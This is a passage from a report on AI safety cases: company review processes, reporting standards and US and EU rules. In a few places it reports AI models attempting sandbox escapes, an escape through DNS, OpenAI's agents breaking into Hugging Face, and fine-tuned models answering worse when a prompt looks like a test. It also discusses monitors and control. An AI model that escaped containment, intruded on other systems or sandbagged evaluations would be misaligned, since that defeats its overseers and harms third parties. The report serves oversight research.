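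He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. If a sandbox blocked 50 escape attempts during a run, a record of only successful escapes would show none. That record would support the containment claim but omit 50 attempts that give reason to doubt the model's alignment.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. A safety case is supposed to work more like Heelan's rule, since the developer has to justify going ahead. How much difference this makes depends on the safety objective the developer has to meet. Neither The Indian Express nor thezvi reports a maximum acceptable risk among the guidelines, and without one the approvers would have to decide each time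 how much evidence is enough.

### Moving a model to wider use

The November document extends the reviews beyond training. OpenAI defines three stages for a model: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The overall claim at each stage is that the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

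The evidence has to change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain about the model's alignment. Once employees let a model use the internet, Slack and the company's code, OpenAI can no longer claim that the model is isolated, so it depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Some of the evidence is about monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

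Tests run before deployment can miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring limited access. A safety case based on the old tests would have needed the same changes.

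It is less clear who reviews each move. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so the group may not see every one. The rule for research jobs is firmer. Raj reports that by mid-November, every job involving AI agents had to be linked to an approved safety case, about six weeks after OpenAI had called such cases an aspiration. With so many jobs, one case presumably covers a whole class of them, and somebody has to check that each job stays within the case's scope. Control Room can confirm that a job has permission to run, but this does not show that the argument behind the permission still holds.

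OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any training run or release. Readers can therefore judge whether its guidelines are sensible, but not whether a particular safety case meets them. For instance, they cannot tell whether OpenAI claimed, in any safety case for the run that escaped through DNS, that escape was impossible or only unlikely.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They leave open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI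 has published perplexity results for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without approaching the threshold.

### Safety case reviews at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind made safety cases part of its release process earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as an assessable argument that the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities had fallen to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body would have to review and approve the safety case before the model's general release.

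The current rules are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by giving substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google has also added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant risks. The review works as follows:

1. Google tests how close the model is to each level.
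2. If the model has reached one, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk through red teaming, automated tests and analysis of possible threats.
3. If the level is a CCL, they add a safety case to this assessment.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. After deployment, Google may update the safety case in response to incidents or other new information, and material updates go back for review.

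Google reviews safety cases for misuse before external deployment. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, it also reviews them before high-risk internal deployment. Google does not require this review for further development, whereas OpenAI now wants the safety argument before training continues. An incident like the one at Hugging Face might therefore happen at Google before any safety case was due. Google has a Tracked Capability Level for models stealthy enough to undermine human control and periodically assesses the risk from using such models internally, but that level does not require a safety case.

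The framework also lets reviewers consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. That can be true of a single release, but if two developers each cite the other's model, both can conclude that they have added little risk without accounting for the total risk from both models.

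Google describes its governance structure in only three sentences and does not name the body that reviews safety cases. Google (2026) states in a separate report on responsible AI that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the forum may be that body. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

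Google's review does not include publishing the safety case. Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A successful safety case concludes that the risk has been mitigated, so the cases Google relies on to release a model would not normally trigger this disclosure.

Under the CCL rule, if a Google model card or framework report states that a model has reached no CCL, the framework did not require a safety case for it, and the safety argument depends entirely on the capability tests. If a model has reached one, a reader would need at least the claim, its scope and the name of the reviewing body to know what Google approved.

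Google DeepMind has published at least one safety case. It argues that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to secretly work against its developer. Outside reviewers raised new concerns about how much the argument covered and whether it was fit to support decisions. They could review it without being members of the Launch Review forum because it was public.

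## Reporting standards, templates and machine-readable formats

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write safety arguments to their own rules, so a reader who has learned to check one company's documents has to learn a new approach for the next. A shared standard would help, but the available ones cover different parts of the link between a claim and its evidence. An ISO standard and several templates specify how to structure the argument. STREAM and Audit Cards specify what to report about a test. Acceptance Cards specify how much evidence is enough, though only for one narrow claim. Machine-readable formats let software find each item.

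### ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is an international standard for systems and software engineering. Its second part, first published in 2011 and revised in 2022, specifies the assurance case, which extends the safety case to claims about security, reliability and other properties. An assurance case needs a top-level claim about a system, an argument that supports it through smaller claims, and the evidence and explicit assumptions on which the argument is based. Authors can use any notation, including Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

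For the invented explosives classifier, the developer would have to state the assumption that real requests resemble the 300 in the test. But the 2011 edition explicitly sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so an assurance case built on a worthless test could conform as long as it had all the required parts.

### A template for cyber risk, worked through

A template fills in much of the argument in advance. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for the claim that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A developer would work down the template like this (the test scores are invented):

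1. **Objective.** The developer divides overall risk into domains, of which cyber is one. Goemans and colleagues state the acceptable level of risk in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI.
2. **Types of attack.** The developer divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which past experience helps to predict, and novel ones.
3. **Risk models.** For conventional attacks, the developer names an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
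4. **Proxy tasks.** The developer picks exercises that need the same skills, such as "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system. Experts or baseline experiments have to support the choice.
5. **Evaluation.** Apprentices solve 40 of 100 exercises. The model solves 15 alone, and non-experts using it solve 22. The developer can now claim that the model did not bring non-experts up to the apprentice level on these exercises.

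The argument then has to connect results on the 100 exercises to attacks on power stations and water systems. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution and attach to it the separate claim that the exercises and test conditions represent real attacks. This claim has its own box in the template's diagram and needs its own evidence.

The template calls for testing the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is reasonable for human attackers, but it may need evidence for AI models, which sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

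The branch for novel attacks is weaker. Its evidence is that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and respond effectively. This supports the claim that the developer would limit the damage, but it doesn't show that the model is incapable of a novel attack. This seems to be the branch that Feakins and colleagues criticised for going straight from evidence to claim.

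The template could still suit a small model, but it is now mostly of historical interest for the strongest ones. OpenAI first applied safeguards for High cyber capability in February 2026, with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. A developer of such a model would probably find that the model outperforms the apprentices, and would need an argument based on control instead.

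### Types of claim, argument and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a more general framework. Most of them work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They sort the elements of a safety case into types, which may overlap:

| Element | Types |
|---|---|
| Claim | assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
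| Argument | demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, model-based |

The cyber example could count as a capability-based claim with a comparative argument and empirical evidence. These labels help a reviewer decide what to check, though they don't make the argument better. For a comparative argument, the reviewer should ask how good the baseline was, for instance whether the apprentices had enough time and the usual tools.

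In this framework, a template arranges the typed elements into a blueprint for a whole safety case, and a pattern is a reusable fragment for a recurring problem. The four patterns deal with capabilities that developers discover only by testing, systems with no known right answers to test against, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

Right answers are often lacking when AI replaces a process that nobody ever certified. Lee and colleagues use a government system for evaluating tenders as their case study. The developer of such a system may only be able to argue that it is no worse than what it replaced, which they acknowledge is weaker than a deductive argument. In a hypothetical case where human evaluators chose the wrong bidder one time in five, an AI system that did the same would satisfy the claim.

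An organization, such as a government department, may build a system on a model it doesn't control. If the supplier updates the model without notice, a safety case whose scope names one version would cover a system that no longer exists.

### STREAM

Better reporting can make evidence more useful even when nobody writes a safety case. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

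| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question, a sample question, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, scoring method, and agreement between graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact version, active safeguards, and the prompts and tools used to bring out the model's best performance |
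| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum score, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, and any notable disagreements |

A reviewer gives 1 point for a satisfied criterion, 0.5 for a partly satisfied one and 0 otherwise. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if they show them to an independent party and include that party's statement in the report.

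*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. It counts 23 criteria instead of 28, probably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met for a single test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
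| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | at most 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the three developers, and eight of those were met fully. No developer met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what would have falsified the conclusion. A developer could therefore improve its report considerably just by copying what its competitors already do.

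Missing details can change what a result means. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. (SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.)

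Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini. STREAM requires developers to disclose such differences, and Reed and colleagues disclose this one.

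The number of questions also matters. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model got about half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{33}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 percentage points either way. A reader who knew only the score could easily see a difference between two models where there was none.

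These details make the evidence easier to judge, but the standard doesn't require a developer to argue that its model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests or conclusions are badly flawed. They praise safety cases for linking evidence to conclusions but consider them more detailed than a model report needs to be.

Still, STREAM includes parts of an argument. A developer has to connect its conclusion to the tests and say which results would have changed that conclusion. To get full credit for the latter, it also has to say whether it registered those criteria beforehand. This makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the score, and a safety case alone would not prevent such a change.

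The scores come from a small sample of reports that were among the most detailed of their time. All three scorers had helped write the standard. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment, which would have helped catch passages they had missed, but other scorers might grade more or less strictly.

### Audit Cards

STREAM has little on who tested the model or who paid them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose reporting this context in a separate document or as part of a model or system card. They reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and interviewed 10 experts, then defined three general principles and six features. They also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive):

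| What the auditor reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, meaning how the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on how the auditors were chosen and paid, and 13 had nothing on access and resources. Readers need both kinds of information to judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Finding no problems in two days with only the public product is weaker evidence than finding none in a month with the safeguards switched off. If a company picks and pays its own testers, a reader may want to know whether those testers have ever published a bad result.

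Reporting practice varied even within one company. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. The Gemini 1.5 document scored 1.44, the best in the survey.

Audit Cards require auditors to justify only their choice of method. An auditor can explain why a test measures skill in virology without showing that the tested model is safe. Audit Card scores, like STREAM scores, measure only reporting. A report gets full marks for the item on review if the auditor states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to say what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial retraining. This would give a test result an explicit scope even if the developer made no safety claim.

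### Acceptance Cards

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, start from a claim and specify the evidence it needs. The claim is about fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. A fine-tuned model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. For example, it may deliberately answer badly in tests and well in ordinary use. Konrad and colleagues call the difference the installed gap:

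$$\text{gap} = r_D - r_E$$

Here $r_D$ is the model's accuracy on prompts that look like ordinary use and $r_E$ is its accuracy on prompts that look like a test. A defence is a change to the training that is supposed to reduce the gap. The authors of a defence can claim a full pass only if it passes all four tests:

| Test | What it rules out | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Chance | On 48 questions in 20 wordings each, the 95% interval for the change in the gap lies entirely below zero |
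| Fresh subjects | A defence that works only on familiar topics | On new subjects (300 questions in the main task), the reduction exceeds two standard errors, calculated in two ways |
| Mechanism | A defence that works differently from how its authors say | The change in the model's weights matches the claimed type of mechanism |
| Transfer | A defence that works on only one task | The gap shrinks by a similar amount on a second task |

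In the reliability test, only the 48 questions count as independent trials, not all 960 combinations of question and wording. The reworded requests for the explosives classifier are treated the same way.

Konrad and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a published defence, against the standard on one small model, Gemma-2-2B-it. SafeLoRA failed all four tests under a strict reading of its claimed mechanism and three of the four under a looser reading. The gap shrank by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 16-point reduction to a 6.3-point increase. The reduction on fresh questions was too small, and the effect on the second task differed by 27.3 points.

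Whether SafeLoRA passes the mechanism test depends on how its claim is labelled. Konrad and colleagues labelled it "attack-targeted", a term its developers did not use. Read strictly, that label means SafeLoRA targets harmful changes specifically, but the measurement suggested that it shrinks the update to the model in general. If the claim is relabelled as shrinkage, SafeLoRA passes the test.

The result doesn't show that SafeLoRA fails at its original purpose. *Safe LoRA* (2024) tested, among other things, whether the defence kept models safe when they were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, sometimes mixed with 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries. A model could resist learning from harmful examples and still behave differently in tests.

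None of the 46 combinations of method and setting achieved a full pass, but some were baselines rather than defences, and only SafeLoRA had results for all four tests. Konrad and colleagues record a missing test as missing evidence, not as a failure, which is one of the standard's better features.

A defence called AC-AdamW came closest to passing, but its result shows a weakness in the standard: a defence could close the gap completely by reducing a model to random guessing. AC-AdamW reduced the gap by 15.6 points in the reliability test, but accuracy in ordinary use also fell by 11.9 points, from 52.9% to 41.0%. By the formula above, accuracy in tests must have risen by only 3.7 points, so about three quarters of the improvement came from making the model worse in ordinary use.

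Konrad and colleagues require authors to report this loss but do not make it a condition for passing. They leave users to set their own minimum accuracy, although a minimum in the standard itself would stop a model with ruined accuracy from passing in full. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also treats accuracy and harmfulness as linked, and measures both for four models fine-tuned on several datasets.

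### Hazard records that software can read

A system card is usually a long PDF, so a company that uses 50 models cannot easily tell which ones have a newly discovered weakness. Software security has a partial solution in CVE identifiers, which give each publicly known flaw a shared number. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and three colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025) propose something similar for AI safety. Their Hazard-Aware System Card would keep a running record of a system's security and safety problems, and each safety hazard would have its own AI Safety Hazard (ASH) number.

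An entry for the invented classifier might contain the following, though the layout and number are made up:

```
hazard:    ASH-0000-0001
problem:   classifier passes requests disguised as fiction
affects:   classifier 1.2
status:    fixed in 1.3
```

A customer's software could read this entry and flag every product that still uses version 1.2. Gohar and colleagues' Defeater Cards also record a version.

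Calling a flaw "fixed" is a stronger claim for AI than for most software, because a programmer can often remove the faulty code, but retraining a classifier usually only lowers the chance that a disguised harmful request gets through. An entry marked "fixed" would need a link to a test and a measured miss rate for a customer to tell how much had changed.

The hazard format, HeX, is modelled on VEX, an existing format in which suppliers state whether a known flaw affects their product. A supplier that answers "not affected" in VEX must give a reason. If HeX kept that rule, each "not affected" entry would contain a small safety argument.

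### CycloneDX and generated cards

CycloneDX is an open format for listing the components of a piece of software, with fields for model cards. NVIDIA has built a tool that writes model cards and can produce them in a CycloneDX-compliant form. The tool collects a model's code, settings and documents, uses a language model to extract the relevant facts, and turns the results into a readable card. The card has an overview and four sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

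In NVIDIA's own tests, the tool filled in 91% of the fields, and 76% of the filled fields were correct. When the testers removed the models' documentation and left only the code and settings, it filled in 61%, and accuracy fell to 28%. The two accuracy figures cover different sets of fields, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But 28% accuracy is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that the tool leaves a field blank instead of guessing.

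The published breakdown by model covers only the overview, where accuracy was about 80% or higher for every model or group listed. Overall accuracy was lower, so the other four parts, including the one on safety, may have been less accurate. A wrong entry about a safeguard could do more harm than an empty field, because readers can see that the information is missing and ask for it.

CycloneDX 1.6, released in 2024, has fields for a claim, the evidence, any counter-evidence, and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A program could use these fields to find every claim that relied on a withdrawn test, much as jPipe can within its own files. NVIDIA's tool probably doesn't fill in these fields, since the company describes it as producing model cards.

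### Who uses these standards

Most of the evidence of use comes from the people who proposed each standard:

| Standard | Evidence of use | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 | An established engineering standard, but no leading AI developer seems to claim conformity | Little about use in AI |
| Cyber template | Later researchers cite it, but no developer seems to have published a completed version | Influence on research |
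| Lee and colleagues' framework | Their own case study of a tender system | A trial by its authors |
| STREAM | Its authors scored three reports written before it existed | How developers reported without it |
| Audit Cards | Its authors scored 20 reports, nearly all older than the proposal | How auditors reported without it |
| Acceptance Cards | Its authors' own audit | A trial by its authors |
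| Hazard-Aware System Card | A proposal by Red Hat staff | Publication only |
| CycloneDX model cards | NVIDIA's tool, which Oracle has added to its cloud infrastructure | Adoption by at least one other company |

Oracle is the clearest outside adopter, but the evidence comes from NVIDIA's announcement, which doesn't include the number of cards Oracle has produced or published. The cards are descriptive, so an organization can adopt the tool without making safety arguments.

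Acceptance Cards are too new to judge. In May, Konrad's web page for *Acceptance Cards* (2026) listed the paper as under review for the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The standard comes with software for running the audit, so developers of other defences could try it without building their own.

STREAM has better prospects of adoption than most reporting standards, because staff at AI companies commented on the draft and three companies' safety teams saw how their reports had scored. If later reports meet any of the seven criteria that all three reports missed, STREAM may have had an effect, but Reed and colleagues think model reports were already becoming more detailed, so the improvement might have happened anyway. A developer's statement that it follows STREAM would be better evidence, particularly if the developer also published its own score. Legal requirements, such as the EU's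 documentation forms, can bring about adoption even when developers don't volunteer.

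## What EU and US state rules require developers to justify

In the European Union, a code of practice linked to the AI Act calls for one document that gives facts about a model and another that explains why its risks are acceptable. California and New York require developers to publish descriptions and summaries of results, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit. The only full safety argument these rules call for goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it.

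### The EU form for facts

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

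*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form to make compliance easy for providers. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the model's architecture (suggested length: 20 words), its intended uses, the sources of its training data, and the energy used in training. The suggested lengths add up to about 3,000 words, roughly a tenth of the average system card from a large developer.

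Each field is marked for one or more of three readers: the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models; national authorities; and companies that build products on the model. No field is marked for the public. The AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, for example, while the other two get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. Providers must give product builders the fields marked for them without being asked. The authorities get theirs only if the AI Office asks, and it may ask only for items it strictly needs.

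The two fields about countermeasures both concern the training data. One covers how the provider looked for unsuitable sources, such as illegal material, and the other covers how it looked for biases. There is no field for the results of safety tests or for filters around the finished model. The "Decision rationale" field comes closest to an argument, with 200 words for how and why the provider made its main design choices. But those reasons don't have to support a claim that the model is safe, so "We used a smaller filter because it was cheaper" would be an acceptable entry.

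### The EU report for reasons

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments. The seventh is to write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the report to contain:

- "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including the safety margins
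- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

This is close to a safety case. The first item is the argument, and the second covers much of what engineers call scope and defeaters. The measure doesn't prescribe a notation, so a developer can write the justification in ordinary prose.

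The developer also chooses its own definition of "acceptable". For each risk, it normally sets measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm and allows developers to estimate risk in words such as "moderate". Readers could have the same trouble interpreting these estimates as they have with Anthropic's "low" and "very low".

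The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error. The risk may grow after the assessment, the tests may have understated it, and people may find ways around the countermeasures. Suppose (all the figures are invented) that a developer puts a tier at 60% on a set of hacking tasks and that its model scores 45%. Better prompts raised the scores of earlier models by up to 10 points, and tools added after release raised them by up to 8 more. The new model might then reach

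$$45\% + 10\% + 8\% = 63\%$$

A gap of 15 points is too small. The developer could apply the higher tier's safeguards now or show that the two gains don't add up in this way. Either would be more useful to a reviewer than the 45% score alone.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide evidence for every safety countermeasure by describing what it did, how the countermeasure is robust enough against people trying to defeat it, and what its limitations are. The developer must also report how it ran each relevant test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection matters because a developer could otherwise choose flattering examples. The STREAM review of three reports from 2025 found that no developer had fully met the criterion of giving even a sample question.

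Five samples are still very few. If the developer had graded 10% of the answers wrongly, the chance that none of the five would show it is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and for any test that carries much of the argument it probably should.

### When the justification stops holding

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Such grounds include a condition it listed beforehand coming true, a change in the model's abilities, new evidence that the tests were misleading, and a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

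The words "or a similar one" could mean that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a company with comparable models had to consider whether its own justification still held. Anthropic did something like this in its August risk report, lowering its confidence in one claim because of the incident.

Each condition a developer lists becomes a ground for an update if it comes true, so a cautious company might list only unlikely ones. This resembles the defeater hacking that Gohar and colleagues warn about, although the other grounds for an update apply whether or not the developer thought of them.

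If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim version without delay and include everything required by Measure 7.2 in it. The AI Office can therefore receive the developer's reasons about three weeks before most of the evidence for them. Until that evidence arrives, the AI Office cannot check the developer's claims, and the model might already be on sale.

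Signatories do not have to give the AI Office a Model Report until they place the model on the market. During development, they agree to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues call for lighter tests at this stage. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was still unreleased, so a rule of this kind would not have required its developer to give a regulator a justification for it before the incident.

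CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard went far beyond what the industry was doing. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction with its numbered claims. The Code still appears to require more of Google than the company's own framework, which requires a safety case only for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. Measure 7.2 has no such threshold, so if the chapter covers a Google model below that level, Google still has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable, perhaps by arguing that it can't cause severe harm.

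### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies to few of them, so most will probably need only the form and a copyright policy.

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It therefore accepted the document that requires an argument and declined the one that collects facts, though declining the Transparency chapter does not free it from the duty behind it. xAI has to show by some other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

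Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies outside the Code if they sell in the EU, but they can choose another way to show that they comply, which might not resemble Measure 7.2 at all.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission (2025) said that for signatories, it would focus on whether they follow the Code.

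A developer that signs the Code therefore makes a promise that the AI Office can now check. Signing does not prove compliance, and Samwald and colleagues state that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations under the Act. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a summary of its Model Report, but they cannot tell from the summary whether the justification behind it is detailed or sound.

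### California requires summaries

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which have to publish two kinds of document.

The first is a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, countermeasures and the security of model weights. One of the ten is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model. The company must describe how it decides that a countermeasure is adequate, but it need not publish its reasons for any particular decision.

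The second document is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. It contains basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, plus "summaries" of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet this requirement by publishing the information in a system card.

If the invented classifier from the start of this report screened for nerve agents instead of explosives, it would fall under the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could write that it had assessed the risk of chemical weapons, that the classifier had missed none of 300 harmful requests, and that outside specialists had written the requests. That entry would seem to cover the assessment, the result and the outsiders' role without containing any claim or argument.

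SB 53 uses the word "justification" in its rules on these documents, but for other purposes. A large developer must justify material changes to its framework, and any developer must justify redactions to a document it publishes. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, but it does not state what probability of such an incident would be acceptable. The safety objective that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration specified both the harm and its acceptable probability.

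This was deliberate. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and contrasted it with SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor had vetoed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It assessed only the law's text, so it doesn't show whether companies comply.

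Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check whether they keep them, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its point is easy to confirm from the duties themselves, because a summary of results is hard to check if nobody outside the company has the results.

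### New York requires more detail

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's amended RAISE Act requires nearly the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten subjects. California's version lacks "in detail". For each new model, New York requires "summaries of" the same assessments and results.

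More detail would help a reader, but it would not by itself justify a safety claim. A developer could write ten pages on how its monitoring works without stating how many attacks it misses or why that number is low enough.

The penalties, however, discourage specific promises. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework may have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer a promise to "use appropriate monitoring" over a promise that "monitoring will detect 99 in 100 attempts", which is easier to break. The vaguer promise may not be enough if New York's new oversight office reads "in detail" strictly. Much will depend on how the office treats the first few vague frameworks it sees.

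### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It goes further than the laws in California and New York because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Some parts, such as a ban on false statements, start in January 2027. The requirements for audits, frameworks and transparency reports start in January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

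Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Auditors check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, which is a narrower task than that description may suggest. The National Law Review summarises the duty as "audits of safety-framework compliance", and the law firm Akerman writes that auditors will determine whether developers follow "their stated protocols".

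A safety argument based on a framework needs two claims:

1. The developer follows its framework.
2. A developer that follows this framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

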